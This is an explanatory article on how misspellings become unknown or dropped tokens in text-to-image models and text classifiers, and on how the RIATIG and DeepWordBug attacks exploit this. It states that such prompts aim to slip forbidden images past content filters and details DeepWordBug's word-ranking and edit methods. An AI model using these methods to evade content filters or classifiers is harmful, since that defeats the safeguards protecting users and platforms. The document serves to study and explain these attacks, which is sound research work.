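# Misspellings that become an unknown token in text-to-image models, and how attackers use them

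## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt

A text-to-image model produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. Most research systems of the 2010s were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Much larger systems followed, including OpenAI's DALL·E and DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the open-source Stable Diffusion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion had more than 10 million users within two months of its release.

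A text-to-image model first runs the prompt through a tokeniser, a program that cuts the text into units and gives each unit a number. The rest of the model works only from these numbers. In some models the units are whole words from a fixed list. Any misspelling that isn't on the list gets the number of a shared entry called the unknown token, so two different misspellings can give the rest of the model the same input. In *RIATIG*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) described an attack that uses this. From a set of misspellings that the researchers take to be equivalent for the model, the attacker keeps the one that looks most like ordinary text.

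### From the prompt to the picture

Take the prompt "a red bus parking in a lot". A simple tokeniser splits it at the spaces into seven words and looks up each word in its vocabulary, the fixed list of units for which it has a number. Suppose that "a" has the number 4, "red" 31, "bus" 87, "parking" 412, "in" 9 and "lot" 655. (These numbers are invented, though the real ones are just as arbitrary.) The prompt becomes

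4, 31, 87, 412, 9, 4, 655

and the letters are gone. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), in *Between words and characters*, a history of tokenisation, describe what finally reaches a language model as "nothing but a sequence of integers".

The integers are arbitrary labels, so "bus" (87) isn't more similar to "red" (31) than to "lot" (655) just because their numbers are closer. Each integer identifies a row in a table. The row holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that training has adjusted to be useful for the model's task. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes each token as retrieving its vector, called an "embedding", from a learned look-up table. If the vocabulary has V entries and each vector has D numbers, the table has V rows and D columns. The token for "parking" (412) retrieves the same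 vector in every prompt, whatever the surrounding words.

The text encoder is the network that adds context, turning the numbered units into the vectors that guide the image generator. *AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a GAN, which RIATIG later attacked, whose encoder is a recurrent network that runs through the caption once in each direction. The encoder joins the vectors from the two passes into one for each word, and joins the final states of both passes into one for the whole sentence. Later systems use larger encoders that were not built for image generation. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces the line from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts, through the text-only model T5 to full language models such as Qwen. The developers of these systems train the text encoder separately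 and then freeze it, so its vectors are the main channel between the words and the picture.

Each word's vector also carries information about the rest of the prompt, but the image generator seems to use less of it than one would guess. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's vector with an average of the vectors that the same word gets, at the same position, in unrelated sentences. This removes everything that the rest of the prompt contributed. On three recent models, the pictures were about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before, at least when scored by a vision-language model. If that holds more widely, the picture depends mostly on which words reach the generator and in what order, so what happens to any single word before then matters a good deal.

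The image generator starts from random noise. In the diffusion models that *Diffusion Lens* (2024) describes, which is to say most of the current ones, the generator removes the noise step by step under the guidance of the text vectors. AttnGAN works differently: it produces a small image from the noise and the sentence vector, then enlarges and refines it in stages with the help of the word vectors. For each sub-region *j* of the picture it computes a weighted average of them,

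$$c_j = \sum_i \beta_{j,i}\, e'_i, \qquad \beta_{j,i} = \frac{\exp(h_j^{\top} e'_i)}{\sum_k \exp(h_j^{\top} e'_k)}$$

where *h<sub>j</sub>* describes the sub-region as it stands and *e′<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of word *i*, mapped into the same space. The weights for a sub-region add up to 1, and a word whose vector points the same way as the sub-region's gets most of the weight. Where a bus is taking shape, "red" and "bus" should count for a lot and "in" for very little. Stable Diffusion does something similar under the name of cross-attention, which, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, also mixes the text vectors in proportion to how well they correlate with features of the image.

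The same prompt gives a different picture on each run because the noise changes. Two prompts that produce the same numbers have the same range of possible pictures, but they give the same picture only if the noise is also the same.

Liu and colleagues instead count the tokeniser and the table as parts of the text encoder. After the encoder, they place a separate network that converts the text's encoding into an image encoding, which a decoder turns into the picture. This difference doesn't matter for misspellings, because the tokeniser comes first either way.

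### Words that are not on the list

An out-of-vocabulary word is a word that the vocabulary does not contain. Such words will always exist, because the vocabulary is a finite list and people can type an unlimited number of strings. The 26 letters of the English alphabet make 26<sup>7</sup>, or about 8 billion, strings of seven letters, the length of "parking". The largest word list that Liu and colleagues mention has 2.2 million entries, which would cover less than 0.03% of those strings even if every entry were seven letters long.

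Most of those 8 billion strings are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but people do type new names, new words ("covid" was missing from any list drawn up before 2020) and typos, and a single word can be misspelled in dozens of ways. Developers could add the common misspellings, but each would need its own row in the table and enough training examples to make that row useful. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) cites work showing that tokens almost absent from the training data stay under-trained.

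So a system with a list of words needs a rule for the words that are not on it. The traditional rule is the unknown token, a single entry that stands for anything the vocabulary cannot represent, which the literature often writes as UNK. Mielke and colleagues describe how it works. Developers replace the rare words in the training text with UNK, so that the entry acquires a vector of its own, and afterwards any word outside the vocabulary can get the same treatment. Say that UNK has the number 0. Then "a red bus paking in a lot" becomes

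4, 31, 87, 0, 9, 4, 655

and nothing in the sequence records which word the 0 replaced.

### Three kinds of tokeniser

Whether a misspelling becomes an unknown token depends on the size of the tokeniser's units. *Phonemes to the Rescue*, a 2026 paper on multilingual tokenisation, sorts tokenisers by unit size into word-level, subword-level and character- or byte-level methods.

Early language systems mostly worked with whole words, according to *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026). *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) describes the usual way to build such a word-level vocabulary: count the words in a body of text, give each of the N most popular ones its own token, and give all the others one shared out-of-vocabulary token. The misspelling "paking" and a rare but correctly spelt surname would both get that shared token.

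A subword tokeniser can build an unfamiliar word from smaller known pieces. It might cut "paking" into "pa" and "king" and pass on two ordinary numbers. Correctly spelt words are split too. Spingarn and colleagues estimate that T5's tokeniser splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of image captions, and their running example is "cube", which becomes "cu" and "be". Mielke and colleagues point out that the pieces must include every character that will ever turn up. A missing character may still become the unknown token. Even when the tokeniser preserves a misspelling's letters, the model may not make sense of it. Spingarn and colleagues left one benchmark's categories of misspellings and rare words out of their test prompts because the models often failed on them even with their text encoders intact.

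The smallest units in a byte-level tokeniser are bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that starts from all 256 can represent any string, as Schaeffer and Koyejo note. It therefore needs no unknown token for text. Common words may still have their own entries, and the tokeniser uses bytes for the rest. Schaeffer and Koyejo write that most current open language models use either a byte-level tokeniser or one that falls back to bytes. Although 256 bytes already cover any text, vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Gemma 3, and the extra entries make the sequences shorter.

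### Attacks through the prompt

An adversarial prompt is written to make the model produce a picture that someone reading the prompt would not expect. The usual motive is to get past the content filter that services such as DALL·E 2 apply to prompts before generating a picture. A prompt that looks harmless may pass the filter and still produce a forbidden picture.

An untargeted attack aims to make the picture wrong in any way. Zhang and colleagues describe one that changes the picture's content considerably by appending a nonsense word of five random characters to the prompt. A targeted attack aims for a particular result. In RIATIG, for example, Liu and colleagues paired the starting text "a red double decker bus parking in let" (the spelling is theirs) with target images of a clock flying in a blue sky. The attack alters the text until the model's output resembles the target, while keeping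 the text far in meaning from an accurate description of a flying clock. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" more narrowly, for attacks that get malicious images past a model's safeguards, so the clock example is targeted only in the broader sense.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, which is one of the criteria that NIST (2025), the American standards agency, uses to classify attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit prompts and look at the resulting images. A black-box attacker learns less from an image generator than from a classifier because, as Liu and colleagues observe, an image generator returns no confidence score to show whether an attempt came close.

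A white-box attacker can look up a misspelling such as "paking" in the model's vocabulary table to check whether it becomes an unknown token. A black-box attacker can't see that table and has to guess, so Liu and colleagues use a public word list as a substitute.

### The attacker's argument

RIATIG's use of misspellings rests on a short argument, which Liu and colleagues give in a few sentences. Spelt out, it has four premises.

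1. The vocabulary is finite. It lacks most of the strings that a person could type, including a great many misspellings.
2. Misspellings outside the vocabulary become one unknown token. Liu and colleagues' examples are "paking" and "parnikg", which would both turn into the 0 in the sequence above.
3. The model therefore treats them alike. The text encoder receives the same numbers in both cases, and with the same noise the image generator produces the same picture.
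4. So the attacker may swap one misspelling for another at no cost, and should keep the least modified. "Paking" has lost one letter, while "parnikg" has two letters in each other's places, and a human reader will stumble less over the former.

Liu and colleagues write that text-to-image models "usually" represent a finite set of possible words with a dictionary, and they cite two GANs, AttnGAN and DM-GAN. If the dictionary lists whole words, it is natural to infer that a misspelling missing from it becomes an unknown token. But this doesn't follow from the vocabulary being finite, because a byte-level vocabulary is finite too and never turns a misspelling into an unknown token.

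## Why different misspellings become the same input

How a word-level system handles "paking" depends on whether its vocabulary contains the word and, if not, what the program does with missing words. Anyone can check both for AttnGAN, because Xu (2018) published its code. AttnGAN has no unknown token, and the program leaves out words that aren't in its vocabulary. Two misspellings can still give the text encoder the same input, but it isn't the input that Liu and colleagues describe.

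### How AttnGAN builds its vocabulary

Xu and colleagues trained separate AttnGAN models on two collections of photographs with human-written captions. CUB has 11,788 photographs of birds with ten captions each, and COCO has about 120,000 photographs of everyday scenes with five each. Each model's vocabulary consists of the words in its collection's captions, so the bird model may well have no entry for "parking".

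The program converts each caption to lower case and splits it into unbroken runs of letters and digits, discarding punctuation and spaces. It then deletes any character outside ASCII, a basic character set with no accented letters, so "café" becomes "caf". It numbers the distinct strings that remain, starting from 1. The program uses 0 to mark the end of a caption and to pad short captions to a common length.

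Many vocabularies have a frequency threshold. With a threshold of five, for instance, a word needs to occur at least five times to get an entry, and most typos would fail. AttnGAN's code has a line for this, but the line keeps every word that occurs at least zero times, so nothing drops out. The code doesn't aim for any particular size either. The vocabulary has one entry for each distinct string in the captions, plus the end marker, and each entry has a vector of 300 numbers. (The pretrained models come with a saved copy of the vocabulary, which the program loads instead of counting again. Xu presumably built that copy with the same settings.)

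The count covers the captions of both the training and test photographs, so every word in the collection's captions has an entry. Words without an entry therefore never appear in training, only in sentences that users type themselves.

Liu and colleagues also attacked DM-GAN and DF-GAN in the same white-box setting. By their account, these models introduced changes to how the image is generated. DM-GAN's generator reads and writes a memory as it refines the image, and DF-GAN fuses text and image features more deeply. In *DM-GAN*, Zhu (2019) also evaluated that model on CUB and COCO, and the attack used the COCO versions of all three models, so their vocabularies probably come from much the same captions. But the line or two of code that handles words missing from the vocabulary could easily differ between models, so AttnGAN's code doesn't establish how the other two treat those words.

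### Misspellings with their own entries

The "let" in "parking in let" may be a caption writer's typo. Liu and colleagues took that starting text from COCO, whose 600,000 captions were written by people and include typos.

AttnGAN's vocabulary has no frequency threshold, so even a typo that one person made once has its own entry. If "paking" is one of these typos, it isn't an out-of-vocabulary word, and replacing it with "parnikg" changes the encoder's input. A spelling dictionary can't show whether AttnGAN has an entry for "paking", because it would reject the word either way.

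Such an entry may be of little use. Before training, the program fills the table with random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, and a row becomes useful only through the captions that contain its word. If "paking" occurs in one training caption, it comes up in about one pass out of five, because on each pass the program picks one of each photograph's five captions at random. The released COCO encoder dates from pass 100, judging by its file name, so "paking" would have come up about twenty times in some 170,000 training steps.

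If "paking" occurs only in a test caption, its vector still has its random starting values because the word never came up in training. Two such typos would have different random vectors, so they aren't interchangeable, even though neither vector means anything.

### AttnGAN leaves absent words out

When a user types a sentence, AttnGAN's program splits it up in the same way as the captions and then looks up each word. If the word has an entry, the program adds its number to the sequence. If it doesn't, the program moves on to the next word. With the invented numbers used earlier, and assuming that "paking" has no entry, "a red bus paking in a lot" becomes

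4, 31, 87, 9, 4, 655

which has six numbers instead of seven. It's also exactly the sequence for "a red bus in a lot". "Parnikg" disappears in the same way, so the two misspellings are interchangeable with each other and with no word at all.

The other design is common elsewhere. The dictionary code in PyText, a language-processing library, replaces each word missing from the dictionary with the same number, keeping the word's place in the sequence, and tallies the words it replaces. For the bus prompt, the result is the earlier sequence with a 0 between 87 and 9.

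The choice affects the encoder's output as well as the caption's length. With an unknown token, AttnGAN's recurrent encoder would process the token's vector between "bus" and "in", which would change the vectors for the surrounding words and for the whole sentence. The image generator would also have a seventh word vector to use. When the program leaves the word out, the encoder goes directly from "bus" to "in", with no sign that a word is missing.

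Liu and colleagues attacked the pretrained AttnGAN model from Xu's own repository. Unless they changed the code that reads the prompt, it dropped "paking" and "parnikg" rather than turning them into an unknown token. The second premise of the attacker's argument, that misspellings become an unknown token, is therefore false for AttnGAN as released. The third, that different misspellings become the same input, still holds because dropping either word leaves the same input.

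Some of the captions used to train the COCO encoder have words missing. The encoder receives at most 15 words of a caption during training, so if a caption is longer, the program keeps 15 of its words at random, in their original order, and discards the rest. A prompt with a word left out is therefore closer to the encoder's training data than a prompt with a token that never appeared in training.

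### What an unused vector contains

Suppose that a developer added an unknown token to AttnGAN and changed nothing else. Every word in the training captions already has an entry, so the token would never occur in training. Its vector would then never change. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the vector *e<sub>k</sub>* of entry *k* according to

$$e_k \leftarrow e_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_k}$$

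where *L* is the model's error on the current batch of captions and *η* is the size of the step. If entry *k* doesn't occur in the batch, changing its vector wouldn't change the error, so the derivative is zero and the vector stays as it was. An entry that never occurs keeps its random starting values to the end. AttnGAN's optimiser is more elaborate than this formula, but it also leaves such a vector alone.

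The encoder would still compute an output from these random numbers. The effect on the picture would be unpredictable, but it would come from the same vector every time.

AttnGAN already has an entry with an untrained vector, number 0. It serves as padding, which the program strips off before the recurrent network runs, so training never changes its random vector. If someone used this entry as a makeshift unknown token, the recurrent network would process that vector with the rest of the prompt, which would alter the vectors of the other words. The image generator, however, would ignore the misspelling's own position, because it sets the score of every position that holds entry 0 to minus infinity, and since exp(−∞) is 0, the position gets no weight.

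Developers can train the unknown token by setting a minimum word frequency that excludes some words in the training captions, then replacing those words with the token. All the rare words then train the same vector. In COCO, these might be brand names, unusual animals and typos, so the vector can only reflect what is useful across all of them, perhaps little more than that the picture contains something uncommon. A higher threshold gives the token more training examples but also makes more words indistinguishable to the model.

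The misspellings "paking" and "parnikg" are interchangeable because both retrieve the unknown token's vector. Training affects which picture that vector produces, but both misspellings produce the same picture whether the vector is well trained, badly trained or random.

### When two misspellings are interchangeable

Two misspellings *w* and *w′* are interchangeable if putting one in place of the other never changes the numbers that the tokeniser produces. Write *T*(*x*) for the sequence of numbers that the tokeniser produces from the text *x*. The condition is then

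$$T(a\,w\,b) = T(a\,w'\,b)$$

for every beginning *a* and every ending *b* that a prompt could have. Nobody can try out every prompt, but with a word-level tokeniser nobody needs to. It looks up each word separately, so the sequence for a prompt is the sequences for its parts placed one after another:

$$T(a\,w\,b) = T(a)\;T(w)\;T(b)$$

The beginning and ending of the prompt become the same numbers whichever misspelling is between them, so *w* and *w′* produce the same input exactly when *T*(*w*) = *T*(*w′*), where *T*(*w*) is the sequence of numbers that *w* becomes. With an unknown token, *T*("paking") and *T*("parnikg") are both the single number 0. In AttnGAN, both sequences are empty.

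Two strings are interchangeable if they become the same input, so interchangeability is an equivalence relation. If "paking" is interchangeable with "parnikg", and "parnikg" with "prking", then "paking" is interchangeable with "prking". All strings therefore fall into separate groups. Each vocabulary word has its own group, which in AttnGAN also includes its capitalized versions, and all strings without a vocabulary entry form one enormous group.

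The claim about the picture follows in a few steps. Let *E* be the text encoder, *G* the image generator and *z* the noise. The picture for the prompt *x* is

$$I(x, z) = G\big(E(T(x)),\, z\big)$$

If *w* and *w′* are interchangeable, and two prompts *x* and *x′* differ only in that *x* has *w* where *x′* has *w′*, then *T*(*x*) = *T*(*x′*) by definition. The encoder receives the same sequence in both cases, so *E*(*T*(*x*)) = *E*(*T*(*x′*)). The generator therefore receives the same vectors, and if the noise *z* is also the same, the two pictures are identical in every pixel, that is, *I*(*x*, *z*) = *I*(*x′*, *z*).

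For this to work, *z* has to include every random number that goes into the picture. AttnGAN uses two sets: a vector of 100 random numbers that the picture starts from, and another 100 that the generator uses to vary the sentence vector a little before drawing. During training, the encoder also sets about half the numbers in its word vectors to zero at random, but the program switches this off when it generates pictures from a user's prompts. The program also seeds its random-number generator with 100 on every such run.

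Anyone who wants to see the effect should run the two prompts separately, on the same line of otherwise identical files. If both prompts are in one file, the program draws different noise for each line, so the pictures differ. Graphics processors can also round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, even when the prompt is the same.

The proof does not work in reverse. Prompts with different token sequences may still produce indistinguishable pictures, because the difference might have little effect on the output of the encoder or the generator.

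The tokeniser also affects which words become the same input. Xu's repository contains two tokenisers for the same bird model. The research version discards punctuation, so "crown." at the end of a sentence gets the number for "crown". The web service version splits the prompt only at spaces, so "crown." keeps its full stop, matches no entry and disappears. This makes it interchangeable with "paking" rather than "crown".

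### Counting the misspellings of "parking"

An attacker can choose from many misspellings, even among those a single typo would produce. The table shows how many strings of ordinary letters are at an edit distance of one from "parking", meaning that a single change turns one into the other.

| Edit | Example | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | paking | 7 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | parknig | 6 |
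| Substitute a letter | parkimg | 7 × 25 = 175 |
| Insert a letter | parkiing | 8 × 26 − 7 = 201 |
| Total | | 389 |

Replacing one of the seven letters in "parking" with any of the 25 others gives 175 misspellings. Inserting any of the 26 letters at the start, at the end or between two letters gives 208 more, but only 201 of these are different, because seven strings come up twice. For example, inserting an "i" before or after the existing one gives "parkiing" both times.

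No string belongs in two rows, because deletions leave six letters, insertions make eight, swaps change two positions, and substitutions change one. The same reasoning gives 52*n* + 25 strings for any word of *n* letters without a double letter, or 181 for "bus".

Some of the 389 are English words, including "packing", "marking", "barking", "parting", "sparking", "paring" and "parkin", a kind of gingerbread from the north of England. A word has its own number if it occurs in the captions. "Packing" very probably has an entry in the COCO vocabulary. "Parkin" probably doesn't, which would make it an out-of-vocabulary word even though it's spelt correctly. Any typo for "parking" in a caption has an entry too. If 20 of the 389 had entries, a system with an unknown token would map the other 369 to it, and AttnGAN would drop them. In either case, an attacker could replace any of the 369 with any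 other and get the same picture from the same noise.

"Parnikg" isn't one of the 389, because the "k" and "n" it swaps aren't next to each other in "parking". It still belongs to the same group, as do "bsu" and any other string without an entry, no matter how little it looks like "parking".

Liu and colleagues' program deletes one letter or swaps any two, always leaving the first and last letters in place. For "parking", this gives 5 deletions and 10 swaps rather than the full 389. Of these 15 strings, only "paring" is an English word. The program can also insert spaces and replace letters with lookalikes, such as "1" for "l".

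### Spaces, real words and second typos

The next table shows harder cases than a single misspelt word in an otherwise correct prompt. The examples assume a vocabulary in which "park" is number 398, "packing" is number 530, and "paking", "bsu", "pa", "rking" and "ing" are missing.

| Prompt | With an unknown token (0) | In AttnGAN |
|---|---|---|
| a red bus paking in a lot | 4, 31, 87, 0, 9, 4, 655 | 4, 31, 87, 9, 4, 655 |
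| a red bus pa rking in a lot | 4, 31, 87, 0, 0, 9, 4, 655 | 4, 31, 87, 9, 4, 655 |
| a red bus park ing in a lot | 4, 31, 87, 398, 0, 9, 4, 655 | 4, 31, 87, 398, 9, 4, 655 |
| a red bus packing in a lot | 4, 31, 87, 530, 9, 4, 655 | 4, 31, 87, 530, 9, 4, 655 |
| a paking red bus in a lot | 4, 0, 31, 87, 9, 4, 655 | 4, 31, 87, 9, 4, 655 |
| a red bsu paking in a lot | 4, 31, 0, 0, 9, 4, 655 | 4, 31, 9, 4, 655 |

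An attacker would sometimes be wrong to treat an inserted space as just another harmless typo, because it splits one word into two. In a system with an unknown token, "pa rking" produces two zeros and "paking" produces one, so the inputs differ. AttnGAN drops both halves of "pa rking", just as it drops "paking", so the inputs are the same. But a space can also leave a word that is in the vocabulary, as in "park ing", and then the encoder receives "park". The prompts that Liu and colleagues published, written for other models, include "gra ss" and "villa ge". In a word-level system, "gra ss" would probably vanish or become two unknown tokens, while "villa ge" could put a villa in the picture.

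A misspelling that spells another word, such as "packing", gets that word's number. This is more likely with short words. Changing one letter of "lot" can produce "let", "hot", "pot", "dot" or "lit", all of which may well have vocabulary entries.

A model with an unknown token turns "a red bsu paking in a lot" into "a red [unknown] [unknown] in a lot". The encoder receives the number and positions of the misspelt words, but not which is which. The sequence stays the same if an attacker swaps the two words or replaces both with "parnikg". AttnGAN drops misspelt words, so their number and positions are lost too. "Paking" can appear anywhere in the prompt, even ten times, without changing the sequence. If every word is misspelt, the encoder receives an empty sequence.

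### The same as each other, but not as the correct word

"Paking" and "parnikg" are interchangeable, but neither is equivalent to "parking", which has its own number, 412. An attacker can replace "parnikg" with "paking" without changing the model's input, but replacing "parking" with either misspelling removes 412 from the sequence.

AttnGAN treats some misspellings as the correct word because it deletes accented letters. If someone types "parkiéng", the program deletes the "é", finds "parking" and looks up 412, so the encoder receives the correct word even though a reader sees a mistake. A lookalike letter has the opposite effect. The Cyrillic "а" looks exactly like the Latin "a" in most fonts. If it replaces the "a" in "parking", the word looks correct on the screen, but the program deletes the Cyrillic letter, is left with "prking" and presumably finds no entry.

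Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), who worked on image classifiers, use the term "excessive invariance" for a model's failure to respond to differences that people see. Most attacks, including those on text classifiers, exploit the opposite fault, in which a change that people would hardly notice alters the model's output. Word-level vocabularies have both faults. Misspelling "parking" as "paking" changes the encoder's input, although the difference is trivial to a reader. Replacing "paking" with "bsu" then leaves the input the same, even though a reader would now understand "bus" instead of "parking".

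The tokeniser's invariance is excessive when it turns misspellings of different words into the same input. "Paking" and "parnikg" are a poor example, because people also read both as "parking", even though they see that the letters differ. A word-level tokeniser gets its invariances from a list, so anyone with the list can tell which words it will confuse. By contrast, researchers have to search for an image classifier's invariances, which it acquires in training. More training of the encoder or the image generator wouldn't remove the tokeniser's invariances, because the letters are gone before either receives the input.

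## What is lost when an important word becomes unknown

Misspelling "parking" removes the word's number from a word-level model's input, but people can still read the word. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) exploit this difference with DeepWordBug, an attack on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as spam and not spam. The attacker misspells the words that the classifier relies on most, so it has to classify the text from the remaining words.

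Liu and colleagues' argument about text-to-image models closely follows this one, down to the phrase "a finite set of possible words". Gao and colleagues weren't the only ones with the idea. According to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth and colleagues, 2021), HotFlip, another attack from 2018, accepts a change of letters only if the new string isn't in the vocabulary. Unlike DeepWordBug, which is a black-box attack, HotFlip is a white-box one.

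### Scoring the words

Unlike an image generator, a classifier often returns a score for each category, so a black-box attacker can see how much each change helps. DeepWordBug first uses these scores to rank the words. Let *F* be the score that the classifier gives to its original answer for a text of *n* words, and let *u* be the unknown token. The Replace-1 score of word *i* is

$$\mathrm{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, x_i, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, u, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

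A word's importance is the amount by which the score falls when the word becomes unknown. The attacker can't insert the unknown token directly, but replacing the word with gibberish that is certain to be missing from the vocabulary has the same effect. Ranking all *n* words takes *n* + 1 queries, one for the original text and one for each word.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, a 2016 paper, had already proposed interpreting a model's decisions by erasing words to find out which ones it depends on. An attacker can use the same measurement to predict the effect of a misspelling. If the misspelling becomes the unknown token, the Replace-1 score is exactly the drop that misspelling this one word will cause.

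Suppose a classifier gives the review "the soup was cold and dreadful" a score of 0.95 for "negative". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | Score for "negative" with this word unknown | Replace-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| soup | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| was | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| cold | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| and | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| dreadful | 0.54 | 0.41 |

In the second step, the program misspells the words in descending order of score. It swaps two neighbouring letters, substitutes a random letter, deletes one or inserts one. Deleting the "a" turns "dreadful" into "dredful", and the score falls to 0.54, which the classifier still labels negative. The program then turns "cold" into "cokd". With both words unknown, the score might be 0.31, and the classifier now labels the review positive. The effect of losing one word can depend on which others are still there, so the score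 can differ from the 0.36 given by subtracting both Replace-1 scores from 0.95.

A random edit to "cold" could also have produced another word, such as "cod" or "clod". Gao and colleagues consider such collisions very unlikely because a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words, a tiny share of the possible strings. But a misspelling differs from a real word by only a letter or two, so it is more likely than a random string to match another word.

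The program keeps editing until it has used up its edit budget, even if the classifier's output has already changed. Gao and colleagues count a swap as two edits, so a budget of 30 allows 30 deletions but only 15 swaps.

The researchers also tried other ways of ranking the words. The Temporal Tail score of "cold" is the score for "cold and dreadful" minus the score for "and dreadful", so it ignores everything before the word. The Temporal Head score is the score for the text up to and including the word minus the score for the text before it, so it ignores everything after the word. Another score combines the two.

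### What the attack did in 2018

Gao and colleagues attacked two kinds of classifier on eight datasets. One was a word-level LSTM, a recurrent network that, like AttnGAN's text encoder, processes the text in both directions. The other was a character-level convolutional network (CNN) from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015), which also supplied seven of the datasets. The eighth was a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, with spam mixed in. The table gives each classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, with a budget of 30 and the ranking method that worked best for that classifier on average (Temporal Tail for the LSTM and Replace-1 for the CNN).

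| Dataset | Categories | Average words per text | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 4 | 41 | 90.5% → 21.3% | 90.0% → 30.8% |
| Amazon, star rating | 5 | 83 | 62.0% → 17.0% | 61.1% → 25.6% |
| Amazon, good or bad | 2 | 83 | 95.5% → 42.6% | 95.2% → 46.4% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 54 | 98.7% → 28.5% | 98.4% → 74.9% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 85 | 73.4% → 26.5% | 71.0% → 30.0% |
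| Yelp, star rating | 5 | 131 | 64.7% → 20.8% | 63.5% → 27.6% |
| Yelp, good or bad | 2 | 130 | 95.9% → 34.5% | 95.3% → 42.8% |
| Enron spam | 2 | 190 | 96.4% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 76.4% |

On average, the LSTM lost 68% of its accuracy and the CNN lost 48%. These losses are relative to the original accuracy, so the drop from 90.5% to 21.3% counts as a 76% loss.

DeepWordBug pushed the LSTM's accuracy below 50%, the level expected from random guessing, on all three datasets with two categories. Losing random words should only push accuracy towards 50%, but DeepWordBug removes the evidence for the right answer and leaves whatever points to the wrong one. When Gao and colleagues misspelt randomly chosen words instead, the LSTM lost only 7% of its accuracy on average.

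In the Enron emails, the unknown token not only erases a word but also signals spam, because about 70% of the unknown tokens in that dataset occur in spam. An attacker can therefore make a legitimate email look like spam more easily than the reverse, which is not much use to a spammer. The attack still worked on AG's News, where the token is hardly associated with any category.

With a budget of 30, substitutions could misspell almost three quarters of the words in a 41-word news item, against 16% in an average Enron email. The random baseline lowered the LSTM's accuracy on AG's News by only about one percentage point, which is hard to believe if it misspelt that many words. Gao and colleagues report that many attacks succeed with a budget of only five, so the effect doesn't depend on misspelling most of the text.

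They believe most readers would understand the altered texts. "Breaking nwes" is easy to read, but "The east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve" is harder, and a reader who has never heard of Carthage, Texas, might not recover the name.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence on readability in *TextBugger*, which presents a later attack that usually changes fewer words. Crowd workers labeling texts that had fooled a classifier gave 94.9% of them the original label, against 95.5% for unaltered texts. But people can understand an altered text and still notice the changes. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people who compared long articles often missed DeepWordBug's changes, yet located 96% of them when they knew about the attack and read carefully.

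### Signs that the misspellings collapse

If every misspelling becomes the same unknown token, how a word is misspelt shouldn't affect the LSTM's output. Gao and colleagues found roughly this, and the choice of words to misspell mattered more than the type of misspelling. Substitutions, deletions and insertions did about equal damage, and swaps did less only because each counted double toward the limit on changes.

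Varying the vocabulary size between 5,000 and 20,000 words also made little difference, which makes sense because a string like "dredful" is probably missing from all these vocabularies. The altered texts also worked on models other than the one they were made for, cutting accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Some of these models had different word vectors, but a different vector for "dreadful" doesn't help when the misspelling becomes an unknown token.

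The clearest sign comes from a test with a spelling corrector, which changes the text before the classifier's tokeniser runs. The LSTM started at 88% accuracy.

| Change to each chosen word | Accuracy after the attack | With the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
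| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Without the corrector, accuracy differs by at most three percentage points across the six kinds of misspelling. With it, accuracy differs by up to 48 points, because the corrector examines the letters before the vocabulary lookup and can recover some of the original words but not others.

### Damage without an unknown token

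The character-level CNN reads text using an alphabet of 70 characters and has no word list, so "dredful" can't become an unknown word. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun hoped that a model working on characters would learn to cope with misspellings. The CNN still lost almost half its accuracy, so misspelt words becoming unknown can't be the only reason misspellings reduce accuracy.

DeepWordBug also erases some information in this model. It replaces single characters with spaces, which the network represents as vectors of zeros, as it does any character outside its alphabet, but the rest of the word survives. In one example, the program turned "could" into "co ld" and "reform" into "ref rm". The network failed to use the remaining letters and changed its label for a story about a Saudi trial from world news to science and technology.

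The LSTM's 68% fall and the CNN's 48% fall come from different ranking methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure the contribution of the unknown token. With Replace-1 for both, the LSTM lost 63% and the CNN 49%, and most of the remaining gap comes from DBPedia and Enron. On the other six datasets, the LSTM lost about 62% and the CNN about 57%, and on AG's News the CNN lost more than the LSTM.

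In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tested the same edits on classifiers with word, character and subword inputs, and found the character and subword models more vulnerable than the word-level one. A single edit per sentence could cut the accuracy of BERT, a subword model, from 90.3% to 45.8%. Their explanation is that an attacker can do little to a word-level model besides make a word unknown, while every edit gives the other models a different input, and one of those inputs may do far more damage than the rest.

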